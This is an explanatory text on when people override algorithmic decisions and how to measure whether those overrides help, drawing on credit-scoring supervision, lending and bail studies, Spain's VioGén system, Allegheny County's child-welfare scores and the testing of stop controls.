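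A credit score represents odds of repayment. *Credit Scoring Models* (1997), a bulletin from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises US national banks, gives an example in which a score of 200 means 60 good accounts for each bad one, so about 1.6 per cent of the loans go bad. If the economy worsens and the odds fall to 30 to one, that share roughly doubles, although the scorecard still ranks applicants correctly. Loan officers cannot fix this by overriding single cases, because every applicant has become riskier. The lender has to raise the cutoff or replace the scorecard.

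A lender makes a low-side override by approving an applicant who scores below the cutoff, and a high-side override by refusing one who scores above it. Suppose 10,000 people apply for a loan and 6,000 of them score above the cutoff.

| Score | Approved | Refused | Total | Override rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above the cutoff | 5,700 | 300 | 6,000 | 5% (high-side) |
| Below the cutoff | 120 | 3,880 | 4,000 | 3% (low-side) |

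Each rate is a share of the applicants on that side of the cutoff, which is the definition the OCC recommended. The same 120 approvals are also 1.2 per cent of all applicants and 2.1 per cent of the 5,820 loans granted, so two lenders that report different rates may be overriding equally often.

Lenders can also leave overrides out of the count. Some replace the single cutoff with a band, say from 190 to 210, and send everyone in it to an analyst. They then count only approvals below 190 as low-side overrides. The OCC considered this inappropriate and wanted banks to count all approvals below the upper score. Suppose 500 of the 4,000 applicants below 210 fall within the band, and analysts approve 200 of them in addition to the 120 approved below 190. The lender's method gives a low-side override rate of 3.4 per cent (120 of 3,500), while the OCC's gives 8 per cent (320 of 4,000).

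The OCC also sorted overrides by reason. A policy override follows a special rule for certain kinds of application, so the officer may not have exercised any judgement. An intuitive override comes from "gut feeling". Lenders have most reason to trust an informational override, which uses a fact that the scorecard lacks, such as the applicant's large deposits at the bank.

### Why lenders limit overrides

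Low-side overrides can be expensive because one default wipes out the profit on many good loans. If a repaid loan earns the lender $500 and a default costs it $5,000, lending is profitable on average only when the chance of default is below about 9 per cent. If 15 per cent of the 120 low-side borrowers default, the lender loses $39,000. If officers use their extra information to pick 120 borrowers of whom only 5 per cent default, the lender gains $27,000. Officers therefore can't justify a low-side override just by showing that the borrower will probably repay, since 85 per cent of the borrowers in the loss-making group do repay.

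Experimental evidence gives lenders some reason to doubt their staff. *Rise of the Machines*, a randomised experiment in car loans, found that algorithmic underwriting produced 10.2 per cent higher profits and 6.8 per cent lower default rates than human underwriting. People did about as well as the algorithm on simple, low-risk loans but much worse on risky and complex ones, where a lender might most want a person's opinion. The gap was also wider where the underwriters' own interests were more likely to conflict with the lender's. However, the experiment did not test officers who normally follow the score and occasionally override it.

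Overrides can also bias the data a lender uses to build its next scorecard. If officers approve low scorers only when they have large deposits, these borrowers will probably repay better than others with the same score. A scorecard built from approved loans would then understate the risk of lending to low scorers, unless its developers knew which loans were overrides and why they were approved.

The third reason is the risk of unequal treatment. US law forbids lenders to discriminate by race, sex, national origin and several other characteristics. The FDIC warned that the risk grows as staff have more discretion and as more people may use it. In 1999 Deposit Guaranty National Bank settled a case with the US Department of Justice over home improvement loans. The bank had given its officers broad discretion to override a custom scorecard. White applicants were significantly more likely than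 black applicants to get a loan with a score below the cutoff, and significantly less likely to be refused with a score above it.

Overall override rates would not show such a pattern. The next table splits the applicants from the earlier example into two equal groups, again with invented numbers.

| Override | Group A | Group B | Both groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refused above the cutoff | 100 of 3,000 (3.3%) | 200 of 3,000 (6.7%) | 300 of 6,000 (5%) |
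| Approved below the cutoff | 90 of 2,000 (4.5%) | 30 of 2,000 (1.5%) | 120 of 4,000 (3%) |

A gap like this needs an explanation but does not prove discrimination, because more people in group A may have had deposits or collateral. The OCC told examiners to compare refused applicants from a protected group with approved applicants who had similar scores, and to check whether the refused applicants were equally well qualified.

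A lender that limits overrides can still discriminate, because its scorecard or data may be biased. Associates National Bank, which settled a case in 2001, required a higher score from people who applied in Spanish. The FDIC also describes a hypothetical lender that counts all the years white applicants have worked in an occupation, but only the time Hispanic applicants have spent with their current employer. The scorecard then produces a discriminatory score without an override. Staff who are not allowed to change the result may still be able to change the inputs, as with the fixed-answer interviews in Poland's job centres.

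### What supervisors ask of banks

In its 1997 bulletin, the OCC listed "excessive overrides" among the problems its examiners had found and was concerned that too many would defeat the purpose of a scoring model. It asked banks to set a maximum override rate, decide who may override a score and under what circumstances, and produce a special report tracking all overrides by reason. It also asked them to measure how the overridden loans performed and phase out any type of override that did not prove effective. The OCC saw a high rate as a possible sign that the scorecard lacked an important factor, as well as a possible failure of discipline. It accepted a temporary rise while staff got used to a new system.

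People in lending sometimes cite 10 per cent as the highest acceptable override rate, but neither the OCC's bulletin nor the FDIC's article contains this figure. The OCC let each bank set its own figure and said that a reasonable rate depended on the product, how the bank used the model and how far it had moved from human to automated decisions. The 10 per cent ceiling is best treated as industry lore, and it means little unless lenders all calculate the rate in the same way, as the cutoff band showed.

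Fair-lending examiners look for similar weaknesses. The 2009 edition of the US agencies' joint examination procedures lists risk factors for discrimination in loan approvals, including unclear guidance on credit-score overrides, poor records of the reasons for them and a relatively high share of overrides. The FDIC's article adds that examiners should analyse low-side and high-side overrides separately.

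On 17 April 2026 the OCC rescinded the bulletin, together with its 2011 guidance on model risk, and announced a replacement issued jointly with the Federal Reserve and the FDIC. According to the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the new guidance sets no enforceable standards, and supervisors will not criticise a bank for failing to comply with it. The agencies expect it to matter mostly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It does not cover generative AI, AI agents, or fixed rules that have no statistical basis. The announcement does not mention overrides.

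US banks have therefore lost the most detailed official advice on counting overrides, though they may well keep their override policies. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act and the Fair Housing Act still prohibit discrimination, and a bank accused of it would need records showing why officers approved one applicant and refused another. The rescinded bulletin's definitions also remain useful.

Large banks in the European Union may use their own ratings of borrowers to calculate how much capital they must hold against losses. Article 172(3) of the EU's Capital Requirements Regulation requires these banks to document when staff may override a rating's inputs or outputs, and who may approve this. They must record each override and the person responsible, then analyse how the overridden loans perform, including separately for each person. A better rating usually lowers the capital a bank needs, so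 the bank can benefit from a generous override. The article covers ratings of the loans a bank holds, and does not give refused applicants a right to have the decision reviewed.

### A slider for trade creditors

The case for restricting overrides is weaker if lenders know things about a borrower that the model does not. Costello, Down and Mehta tested this in *Machine + Man* (2019) with 428 trade creditors, companies that sell goods to other businesses and let them pay later. All subscribed to Credit2B, a service whose neural network estimated how likely each customer was to pay on time and recommended a credit line.

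On 30 November 2018 the researchers gave a randomly chosen half of the companies an on-screen slider to raise or lower the recommended line. The instructions were to use it to bring in their expertise and private information. The other half saw only the recommendation. Neither group knew it was in an experiment.

Staff already departed from the recommendations before the experiment, when the amount lent differed from the recommended amount by an average of 62 per cent. But many companies required staff to file the Credit2B report when approving credit, and some required a senior manager to agree to a departure. The slider made disagreement easier by letting staff change the figure in the report itself, so the paperwork no longer showed a conflict. In the companies with the slider, the gap between recommended and actual lending grew by 18 per cent more than in those without it.

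Total lending did not change. Companies with the slider made many small cuts and fewer but larger increases, moving credit towards customers with lower scores. Their customers' late payments nevertheless fell by 13 per cent more than those in the other group over the next two months. The companies also sent fewer debts to collection agencies.

The improvement came almost entirely from private firms without social media accounts, about which the model had little information. For publicly traded firms, and for private firms with social media accounts, the slider made no detectable difference. The suppliers' notes suggest they had information the model lacked, such as one customer's promise to pay eventually because the supplier had been generous with its terms from the start.

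For customers that several suppliers were competing over, the slider led to worse payment. But orders also rose by 68 per cent more at companies with the slider than at the others, so some had probably accepted a greater risk of late payment to win sales. The model predicted only payment. A manager who judged these overrides by payment alone would count them as mistakes, even if the extra sales more than covered the losses.

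Random assignment makes it likely that the slider caused these differences, but the follow-up lasted only two months, too short for many bad debts to appear. Credit2B's system did not save the slider movements, so the researchers inferred them from the amounts lent. They had not registered their subgroups in advance, although they based them on earlier theory and checked them with a separate statistical method. One of the three researchers served on Credit2B's advisory board.

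The suppliers dealt with their customers regularly, unlike a loan officer reviewing a stranger's credit card application. *The Value of Man in AI + Man* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) similarly found that, in small-business lending, loan officers added more profit to an AI model's recommendations when decisions used more soft information (knowledge that is hard to put into figures). They added less when their interests conflicted with the lender's. Both studies support allowing informational overrides, but give much less support to intuitive ones.

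### Fair and unfair recommendations, followed alike

In *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues (2025) examined what professionals do when they have no private information about an applicant. The researchers, most of them from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, first recruited 528 people in Italy and Germany to play the applicants. In the lending task, each applicant received 100 units of experimental money, worth €4.30. The money grew to 300 units, and the applicant decided how much to pay back. In the hiring task, applicants added up numbers for five minutes.

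The team used the results to train two kinds of AI. The generic AI considered gender and nationality, and favoured men and, less strongly, Germans. The fair AI considered neither. Then 1,411 professionals, half from banking and half from human resources, each chose between applicants in 12 pairs. About a third saw no recommendations, a third saw the fair AI's and a third saw the generic AI's. Their pay depended on how one of their chosen applicants had performed. The researchers told the generic AI's users that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

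The professionals followed both kinds of AI to the same small extent. Even when an AI rated one applicant two grades above the other, they chose the better-rated applicant about 55 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by chance. The table shows what they lost as a result.

| Average result | No AI | Generic AI | Fair AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lending: units repaid by the chosen applicant | 109.1 | 109.8 | 107.2 |
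| Lending: units repaid by the recommended applicant | – | 119.8 | 114.9 |
| Hiring: sums solved by the chosen applicant | 59.1 | 59.9 | 59.9 |
| Hiring: sums solved by the recommended applicant | – | 64.8 | 61.2 |

Without an AI, the professionals did no better than picking applicants at random, and an AI did not help them. The recommendations may look better here than they would in a bank, because the researchers trained the models on the same pool of applicants and had no separate test set. Still, the professionals rejected advice that would have earned them more, and when they overrode it, they did not pick out the cases where it was wrong.

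The professionals rarely followed the AI, but the generic AI still affected whom they chose. Without an AI, they favoured women and Germans on average. With the fair AI, the preference for women disappeared. With the generic AI, it became a preference for men, and Italians were also disadvantaged. A small but consistent influence can change the totals over thousands of choices even if it decides few of them. The peer-reviewed version of the study, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, adds that the fair AI did not reduce nationality bias, and that participants' own preferences influenced their choices as much with an AI as without one.

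The researchers call this tendency to reject a machine's advice algorithm aversion, and contrast it with automation bias. The radiologists who accepted wrong suggestions about mammograms did the opposite. The tasks may explain part of the difference, because a banker in this game could not check anything about the applicants and answered to no employer, policy or customer. In interviews with 13 of the participants, the professionals said they would put their company's guidelines before their own view of fairness. They also wanted clearer guidance on when to override and feedback on whether their decisions had been right.

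Encouraging people to question a machine can help under other conditions. *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (ASU News, 2026) reports on a field experiment by Tian Lu of Arizona State University, in which loan officers made more accurate and fairer decisions when encouraged to evaluate AI recommendations critically. The participants in the European experiment already disagreed with the AI very often, so they needed information about when to disagree rather than more encouragement to do so.

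### Whether a refused applicant can reach a person

SCHUFA, a German company, calculates credit scores and supplies them to banks. After a bank refused a woman a loan because of such a score, she asked SCHUFA for details, complained to the data protection authority, and challenged the authority when it declined to act. On a narrow reading of the GDPR, she had no automated decision to contest, because SCHUFA had only supplied a number and the bank could say that its own staff had decided.

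The Court of Justice of the European Union closed this gap in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023). It held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if a third party, such as a bank, "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into a contract. Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors* notes that the Court relied on the finding that a poor score led the bank to refuse a loan "in almost all cases". According to the law firm Michalsons, the case then went back to a court in Wiesbaden, which was to decide whether a German exemption permits such scoring.

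The ruling is in tension with the limits on overrides. In the earlier example, the lender refused 97 per cent of applicants below the cutoff, which might well count as almost all cases. A supervisor could read the low-side override rate of 3 per cent as discipline, while an applicant's lawyer could cite it as evidence that the score determines the outcome. The Court set no percentage, and a bank could argue that its officers had looked at every file and usually agreed with the score. To make that convincing, it would need evidence of what they had examined and how long they had spent.

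In a second ruling, Dun & Bradstreet Austria (27 February 2025), a mobile phone company had refused a woman a contract for €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment. The Court held that she was entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually used to reach her result. A mathematical formula would not be enough, but telling her how different data would have changed the result might help. If the company claims a trade secret, it must show the information to the authority or court, which then weighs both sides' interests.

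An explanation lets an applicant work out which correction to ask for. If the recorded income is wrong, staff can correct it and recalculate the score without an override. If the data are right but the score misses something important, such as a new job that starts next month, the applicant needs a low-side override. Only the credit agency's staff can correct its score, but they cannot grant the loan. An applicant may therefore also have to persuade the bank's staff, who may have the power to grant it.

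The EU's new Consumer Credit Directive, which national laws must apply from 20 November 2026, addresses the lender's part more directly. When a lender uses automated processing of personal data to assess a consumer's creditworthiness, the consumer can ask for human intervention, including an explanation and a review of both the assessment and the lending decision. This applies even if a person took part in the original decision, so the lender cannot avoid the duty by having an employee approve each result.

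None of these rules guarantees that the person who answers has the power to change the result. A call-centre employee can explain a refusal without being allowed to reverse it. If the lender strictly caps low-side overrides and has reached the cap, even a senior officer may have to refuse a good case. A lender could avoid this by counting reversals after a complaint separately and letting reviewers exceed the cap if they record a reason. Applicants would also need to know that the review exists, and reviewers would need to be able to consider facts the score left out.

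### The missing outcomes

A low-side override produces a repayment record. If 10 of the 120 borrowers approved below the cutoff default, the lender can compare that 8 per cent with the rate the scorecard predicted for their scores. If the prediction was 15 per cent, or 18 defaults, the officers probably chose well. Comparing these borrowers with those above the cutoff would be unfair to the officers, since people with lower scores are expected to default more often.

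A high-side override produces no such record, because the lender cannot see whether the 300 people it refused above the cutoff would have repaid. If 285 of them would have repaid, the lender's accounts do not show the officers' mistake. Costello and colleagues note that most lending data do not reveal the good borrowers whom lenders refused.

Their own experiment partly avoided this problem. A supplier that cut a customer's credit line usually still sold to that customer, so the researchers could see how it paid. They had to guess from missing transactions which customers had been refused completely. Gaudeul and colleagues avoided the problem altogether, because all their applicants had decided how much to repay before any professional chose between them, and no bank has that information about the people it turns away.

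The gap also affects officers' behavior. An officer who approves a low scorer may have to explain a default two years later, but one who refuses a high scorer will almost never have to explain losing a good customer. In the earlier model's terms, the possible blame for a false override is high on the low side and close to zero on the high side. Officers who want to avoid trouble therefore have a reason to refuse doubtful applicants whatever their score, and the lender's performance figures will not show the cost.

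Lenders can recover some of the missing information from credit reports, which may show whether refused applicants repaid loans elsewhere. But those loans may have been smaller or had different interest rates, and some applicants will not have found one. Lenders can get more direct evidence by approving a random sample of the people officers wanted to refuse. If the lender approved 30 of the 300 and none defaulted, the true default rate could still plausibly be as high as 10 per cent. Even if it approved all 300 and the true rate were 5 per cent, its estimate would be uncertain by about 2.5 percentage points either way, so a lender of this size would need to combine samples from several years.

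## What override rates show and whether overrides improve decisions

An override rate alone doesn't show how well people supervise a system because, as with clinical alerts, the same rate can come from good overrides or bad ones. Organisations may still be tempted to use it as a measure, since they can usually get it from their own records.

### Two reviewers with the same rate

Three quantities determine the override rate, r:

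r = e × d + (1 − e) × f

Here e is the system's error rate, d is the share of wrong outputs that the reviewer overrides, and f is the share of right outputs that the reviewer overrides.

Suppose a system answers 2,000 yes-or-no questions and gets 100 wrong, so its error rate e is 5 per cent. Two reviewers each check all 2,000 answers. Because each question has only two possible answers, overriding a wrong answer always produces the right one.

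| | Reviewer A | Reviewer B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers overridden (of 100) | 80 | 10 |
| Right answers overridden (of 1,900) | 19 | 89 |
| Override rate | 4.95% | 4.95% |
| Errors left | 39 | 179 |

Reviewer A removes most of the system's errors, while reviewer B leaves more errors than the system would have made alone. A manager who saw only their override rates could not tell which reviewer improved the decisions.

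Reviewer B has some ability to spot errors, overriding 10 per cent of the system's wrong answers and only 4.7 per cent of its right ones. But these overrides do not reduce the number of errors, because right answers are 19 times as common as wrong ones. Overriding reduces errors only if e × d is greater than (1 − e) × f, where e is the system's error rate, d is the share of wrong answers overridden and f is the share of right answers overridden. Here d would have to be more than 19 times f. A more accurate system is harder to improve by overriding, because the required ratio rises as e falls. If the error rate were 1 per cent, d would have to be more than 99 times f.

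Changes in the rate are just as ambiguous. If reviewer A's rate fell from about 5 to 3 per cent, the developer might have halved the system's error rate, or reviewer A might have started catching only 40 per cent of errors instead of 80.

A manager can learn more from the override rate once somebody has measured the system's error rate, e, separately. Reviewers cannot correct more errors than they make overrides, so if the system is wrong in 5 per cent of cases and people override 1 per cent, at least four-fifths of the errors go uncorrected. If people override 20 per cent at the same error rate, at least three-quarters of their overrides are false. To estimate d and f within these limits, an organisation has to find out which outputs were wrong, using later outcomes, an independent second review or planted errors.

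### VioGén and the 95 per cent

Spanish police use a system called VioGén to assess the danger to women who report violence by a partner or former partner. An officer fills in a questionnaire, and the algorithm adds up the weighted answers and assigns a risk level, which determines what protection the police offer. Before a 2025 reform, there were five levels, from "not observed" (also translated as "negligible") to "extreme".

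*The External Audit of the VioGén System* (Eticas, 2022) reports that officers leave the system's risk level unchanged in 95 per cent of assessments. Eticas, an organisation that audits algorithms, concludes that officers are handing their judgement over to the system. The figure comes from a 2014 source, and one passage of the audit misstates it as 95 per cent of officers. Sanz Gallardo's *AI that suggests solutions* (2026) still uses the 95 per cent figure as evidence that human oversight of VioGén has become a formality.

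The figure shows that the algorithm's level was almost always final, but not whether officers examined the cases or how many of the levels they left alone were wrong. The rules also kept the number of changes down because, as Martinez, Garcia and colleagues point out, officers can raise the level but not lower it. An officer who considers a level too high therefore has to leave it, and the case counts as agreement. If half of all wrong levels are too high, even a perfect officer can correct only half of the errors.

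It is also hard to say when a risk level is wrong, because the level describes a probability. According to figures quoted in Techdirt's *Spain Is Using AI For Domestic Violence Risk Assessment* (2024), roughly 8 per cent of women rated at negligible risk and 14 per cent of those rated at low risk have made further reports. If officers had raised every negligible rating, about 92 in 100 of those overrides would have been for women who made no further report. Ignoring effort, and assuming that protection works, raising them all would still reduce total harm if leaving a woman in danger unprotected were more than about 12 times as bad as protecting one who did not need it.

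In 2022, VioGén rated Lobna Hemid at low risk. The police in Madrid accepted the rating, and seven weeks later her husband killed her. Of 247 women murdered after a police assessment, 55 (22 per cent) had a rating of low or negligible, according to an analysis cited by Sanz Gallardo. Among all cases, 45 per cent get the lowest level alone, according to Eticas' *Auditing the use of AI to assess risk*. Murdered women were therefore less likely than others to have had a low rating, which suggests that the ratings contain real information, although the two figures may cover different periods. The figures do not show in how many of the 55 cases an officer had information that should have led to a higher rating.

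Eticas carried out its audit without VioGén's data. In an article republished by Alliance for HOPE, Juan José López-Ossorio, the interior ministry's head of gender violence research, asked how anyone could interpret data they had no access to. This is a fair objection to conclusions about accuracy, but the ministry is partly responsible for the missing data, because it never accepted Eticas's offer to audit the system confidentially and free of charge. The Star's *An algorithm told police she was safe. Then her husband killed her* (2024) reports that the government has refused to open the algorithm to outside audit.

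*Tres sistemas de policía predictiva en España* (Martínez Garay, 2025) presents an evaluation of VioGén by a team at two universities in Valencia, most of which dates from 2022. The team obtained some additional data from the authorities. The available data were consistent with the ministry's claim that VioGén reduces repeat violence. The system was good at identifying low-risk cases, in which further assaults were very rare. It was weaker at identifying high-risk cases, since many women rated at high or extreme risk suffered no further assault. Incomplete data also suggested that women born outside Spain received less effective protection.

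These results are evidence about the system's error rate, e, but provide little evidence about the officers. To judge the overrides, researchers would have to follow women whose risk level an officer had raised and compare them with similar women whose level stayed the same. Even that comparison could mislead, because a higher level brings more protection, and if the protection prevents an assault, the officer's correct override will look like a mistake.

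The system has also changed since the 2014 figure. In an instruction signed on 15 January 2025, the interior ministry's department for security introduced a new protocol for assessing risk (Secretaría de Estado de Seguridad, 2025). According to Sanz Gallardo, the new version, VioGén 2, lacks a "no risk" level and requires officers to collect information about the woman's circumstances that the questionnaire would miss. Both changes could affect how often officers need to override the system, so the old rate may no longer hold.

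### Call screeners and a faulty risk score

Researchers rarely see how people respond to a system's errors in real work, because organisations seldom know, or admit, which outputs were wrong. Allegheny County in Pennsylvania knew which of its child-welfare hotline's risk scores were wrong, and admitted it. Since August 2016, hotline staff have received a score from 1 to 20 for most calls about possible abuse or neglect. They then decide whether to investigate. If the predicted risk that a child will be removed from home is high enough, the software labels the case a mandatory investigation, and a screener needs a supervisor's approval to close it.

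The county later found that a technical fault had put wrong values, often zeros, into some of the calculations. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) recalculated the scores and compared them with the ones staff had seen.

Staff overrode 34 per cent of all mandatory labels by not investigating the case, and 43 per cent of the wrong ones, even though each override needed approval. They did better when the score was too low. Among cases with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60 per cent of those whose score should have been higher and around 30 per cent of the rest.

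The screeners had apparently picked out families who needed help but whom the faulty score had ranked too low. Among investigated families in the same band, social workers offered services to more than half of those whose score had been too low, compared with 15 per cent of the others.

De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest several reasons for this. Screeners heard the call and could look up the family's records, which were correct even when the score was not. They had also learned to make these decisions before the score existed. The software gave them a number without an explanation, which may have made them more inclined to check the records.

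The evidence is limited because the fault was often mild and the recalculated score, though better, is still an estimate. Screeners may have departed more often from scores that were far off without noticing the errors, simply by judging each case on the call and the records. That would make no difference to the families, but it means that the result may not hold for newer staff who have always worked with a score. Staff still investigated more than half of the wrongly labelled cases, though the calls may have justified some of those investigations.

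### Judges who overrule risk scores

In many American courts, a judge deciding whether to release a defendant before trial sees a score for the risk that the person will miss a court date or be arrested again. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) examines 37,855 such cases, decided by 62 judges in a large mid-Atlantic city between 2016 and 2020. The judges overrode 12 per cent of the recommendations to release and 54 per cent of those to detain, or 18 per cent overall.

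A detained defendant has no chance to miss a court date, so the court never learns whether detention was necessary. Lenders likewise never learn whether the applicants they refuse would have repaid. To estimate what detained defendants would have done if released, the researchers used the court's rota, which assigned judges to cases almost at random, so that each judge saw a similar mix of defendants. They measured how often released defendants with low scores offended or missed court under judges of differing leniency, and extrapolated to a judge who released all of them. This gave the expected misconduct rate if the court released everyone up to a given score. They then compared each judge with the algorithm at that judge's own release rate, because a strict judge would otherwise have looked more accurate just by releasing fewer people.

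The overrides raised misconduct among released defendants by an average of 2.4 percentage points, or 15 per cent. About 90 per cent of the judges did worse than the algorithm would have done, and the other 10 per cent did better. Nearly 70 per cent of the judges made overrides that were no better than random. In the journal version of the study, Angelova and colleagues report the same split and add that the judges who did better than the algorithm also outperformed it on fairness.

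More accurate and less accurate judges overrode the algorithm at similar rates for defendants with similar recorded characteristics, so a court administrator could not have told them apart by counting overrides. They differed in how they used facts the algorithm did not have. In a survey, the more accurate judges put more weight on defendants' mental health, drug use and finances, while the less accurate judges put more weight on demographic factors such as race. The less accurate judges were also more likely to detain low-risk defendants after hearing a case in which another defendant had been arrested for a serious violent offence while on release.

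These judges had little opportunity to gather information the algorithm lacked. They generally decided from a written report before the hearing, which usually lasted less than five minutes, and they rarely asked the defendant anything. The result is strong evidence about quick decisions based on written reports, but weaker evidence about decisions made after two days of testimony.

The researchers could also treat misconduct as the only standard because bail judges in this city may consider nothing else, which is not true of sentencing. In the early 2000s, Virginia courts began using a risk score for people convicted of nonviolent felonies, to keep low-risk offenders out of prison. *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2019) found that the scores influenced sentences, but that judges diverted fewer than half of the people the tool recommended for diversion.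 Overall incarceration did not fall, and there was no robust evidence that reoffending did.

Young people reoffend more, so the tool gave them higher scores, but judges regularly departed from those scores and treated them leniently because courts have long regarded the young as less culpable. In the researchers' simulation of judges always following the recommendations, the likelihood of being locked up rose by 15 percentage points for defendants under 23 relative to older defendants, compared with the actual rise of 4. In the journal version, Stevenson and Doleac (2024) conclude that always following the recommendations would have reduced incarceration overall but lengthened sentences for the young.

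A study that scored these judges on reoffending alone would count their leniency as error, though in many cases it was probably a deliberate choice. But their discretion also produced a racial disparity that is harder to defend. They were more likely to be lenient with white defendants who had high scores than with black defendants who had the same scores.

Agreement with a score can be just as hard to interpret. Albright, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, studied bail judges who received recommendations in some cases but not in others. In borderline cases, a lenient recommendation increased lenient decisions by 30 to 40 per cent. The results fit the explanation that a recommendation protects judges from blame if a release goes wrong. If so, some judges who follow the algorithm already wanted to be lenient but feared blame, and the override rate reflects that fear as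 well as their opinion of the score.

### The chance to adjust

Designers sometimes allow overrides to make people willing to use a system at all. Daniela Sele and Marina Chugunova tested whether this works in 2021 with 292 students at ETH Zurich. They summarise the results in *Putting a Human in the Loop* on Oxford Law Blogs. The students predicted how well other people had done in a mathematics test, based on short personal profiles. They could choose advice from a statistical model or another person. The two sources gave almost identical estimates, and the researchers told the students that both were equally accurate on average.

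Students chose the model 66 per cent of the time when they had to accept its advice unchanged, and 7 percentage points more often when they could adjust it. But their adjustments made the predictions less accurate. They were less likely to adjust estimates that were far off than ones that were nearly right, and when they did adjust the far-off estimates, they tended to make smaller changes.

A safeguard should do the opposite. The likely reason is that the students had only the profile, whereas the Allegheny screeners had the call and the records. The model's largest errors presumably concerned people whose results their profiles did not predict, and students reading the same profiles could not tell who those people were.

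Higher uptake can make up for some loss of accuracy if people do worse without the model. Suppose, with invented error sizes, that people working alone are off by an average of 25 points and the model by 15. If 66 per cent of people use the model unchanged, the average error is 18.4 points. If the right to adjust raises use to 73 per cent, the average error falls only if the adjustments add less than about one point to the model's error. The experiment could not show such a benefit, because the students were choosing between two equally good sources.

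### The case for fewer overrides

These studies give an organisation good reason to restrict overrides. Most of the bail judges were in the position Bainbridge described, checking a machine that did the job better than they did. The average loss of 2.4 percentage points comes to roughly 750 more released defendants who missed court or were arrested again. Angelova and colleagues also cite research in which managers who often overrode a hiring test ended up with worse employees. Restricting overrides would also have removed the discretion that Virginia's judges used more generously for white defendants.

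Letting only the best judges override the system is not a practical solution. The bail judges decided about 610 cases each, on average, but the estimates were still too imprecise to assess any individual judge reliably. A court could learn that about six of its 62 judges beat the algorithm but not which six. Experience would not identify them either, since better and worse judges had served for similar lengths of time.

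"Better than most judges" is a modest standard, however. *Man and Machine*, a review by Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026), cites results for six pretrial risk tools, which scored between 0.64 and 0.73 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. At 0.7, a tool comparing a random person who went on to offend or miss court with a random person who did not gives the first a higher risk score only seven times in ten. That leaves plenty of room for a well-informed person to do better. The review finds little evidence on when overrides help and when they harm.

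Private information is the best reason to keep overrides. It helped suppliers who adjusted credit lines for customers the model knew little about, and it seems to explain why some bail judges did better than others. Angelova and colleagues mention a study which found that doctors and their close relatives follow medication guidelines less often than other patients, perhaps because they know more. Like the credit studies, this supports overrides based on information the system lacks, rather than on intuition. An organisation can require reviewers to state that information.

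Rare failures are another reason. Studies of average accuracy mostly cover periods when the system works, but the Allegheny scores went wrong because of a database fault that nobody had planned for. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a reviewer overrides 30 per cent of wrong outputs and 2 per cent of right ones. In a normal month the system is wrong 2 per cent of the time, and the reviewer adds a net 1.4 errors per 100 cases. In a month with a serious fault it is wrong 40 per cent of the time, and the reviewer removes a net 10.8 errors per 100 cases. Overrides reduce errors overall if such faults affect more than about one month in nine.

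Few organisations would keep a system that failed that often, so the number of errors alone will not usually justify overrides as insurance. But errors during a fault may do far more harm than ordinary ones, which would change the calculation. An organisation could also allow few overrides in single cases and switch the system off when something breaks, but someone has to discover the fault first. In Allegheny, screeners were already making up for some of the wrong scores before the county knew about them. If the software had decided alone, every wrong score would have taken effect until the county found the fault.

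The third reply concerns values that the score omits, such as mercy for the young. Restricting overrides need not remove these values. If Virginia wants its courts to be lenient with people under 23, it could write that into the sentencing recommendations, and every young defendant would benefit, not only those who came before a sympathetic judge. Legislators cannot foresee every reason for mercy, so judges would still need some discretion, but mercy would depend less on who the judge was. Spain built a value into VioGén in this way by letting officers raise a woman's risk level but not lower it. It accepts some unnecessary protection so that no officer can reduce the protection the system has given her.

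## How to test an override before it is needed

An organisation can test its override before an emergency, but no single test covers every step from noticing a fault to stopping the machine. Pressing a stop button on a quiet morning shows that the button works, but not whether anyone would notice the fault at the end of a night shift, or whether the person on duty would dare to stop the line.

| Step | Test |
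|---|---|
| Noticing the error and judging it correctly | Planted errors |
| Being willing and permitted to act | Comparison of reviewers' private opinions with their recorded overrides |
| Having a control that works | Functional tests at set intervals |
| Acting in time | Timed drills |

*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) contrasts checklists with empirical tests. An auditor with a checklist might ask whether a stop button exists and whether staff have been trained on automation bias. In an empirical test, staff monitor the system for a set time, and researchers record whether they detect wrong outputs and override them accurately. A checklist is cheap, but an organisation can pass it with an override that fails in use. Empirical tests need people with research skills, and results from one workplace may not apply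 to another.

### Functional tests of the control

In a functional test, a tester uses the control and checks that the machine responds. On a factory robot, this means pressing the button and seeing the arm stop. For decision software, testers can put a fictional case through the system, reject or reverse the output, and follow the case to the end. Following it to the end matters because the screen may show the new decision while the old letter is still in the print queue, or an overnight recalculation may restore the original result.

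A stop button can also break without anyone noticing until they need it. Engineers who design industrial safety systems estimate the average chance that this happens, which they call the probability of failure on demand. Let λ be the rate of undetected failures per hour and T the number of hours between tests. Suppose each test finds every fault and staff repair it immediately. Just after a test, the chance that the control is broken is zero. It then rises in almost a straight line to about λT just before the next test. An emergency can happen at any point in between, so the average is about half the maximum:

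average chance of failure on demand ≈ λT/2

If a control's failure rate λ is 2 × 10⁻⁶ an hour, it breaks about once in 57 years. The average chance that it is broken when needed is roughly λT/2, where T is the number of hours between tests. That is about 0.009 with yearly tests (T = 8,760) and 0.09 with tests every ten years. The approximation works when λT is well below 1, and the exact figure for ten-yearly tests is 0.083. If nobody tests the control for 30 years, the chance that it is broken by then is 41 per cent.

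These chances look small for one machine but add up across many. If a company has 200 machines and each needs an emergency stop once in ten years, it will have about 20 emergencies a year. A stop will then fail in an emergency about once in six years if the stops are tested yearly, and more than once a year if they are tested every ten years.

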